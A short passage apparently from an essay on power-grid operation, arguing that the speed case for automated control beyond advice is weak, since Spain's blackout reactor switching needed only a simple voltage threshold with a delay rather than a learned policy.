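The main argument for going beyond advice is speed. Shi and Wang point out that modern sensors report several times a second, while operators take seconds to minutes to decide. Spain's blackout supports this, because operators had no time to connect some reactors. But connecting them did not require a learned policy, since a voltage threshold with a short delay is enough to switch reactors automatically.
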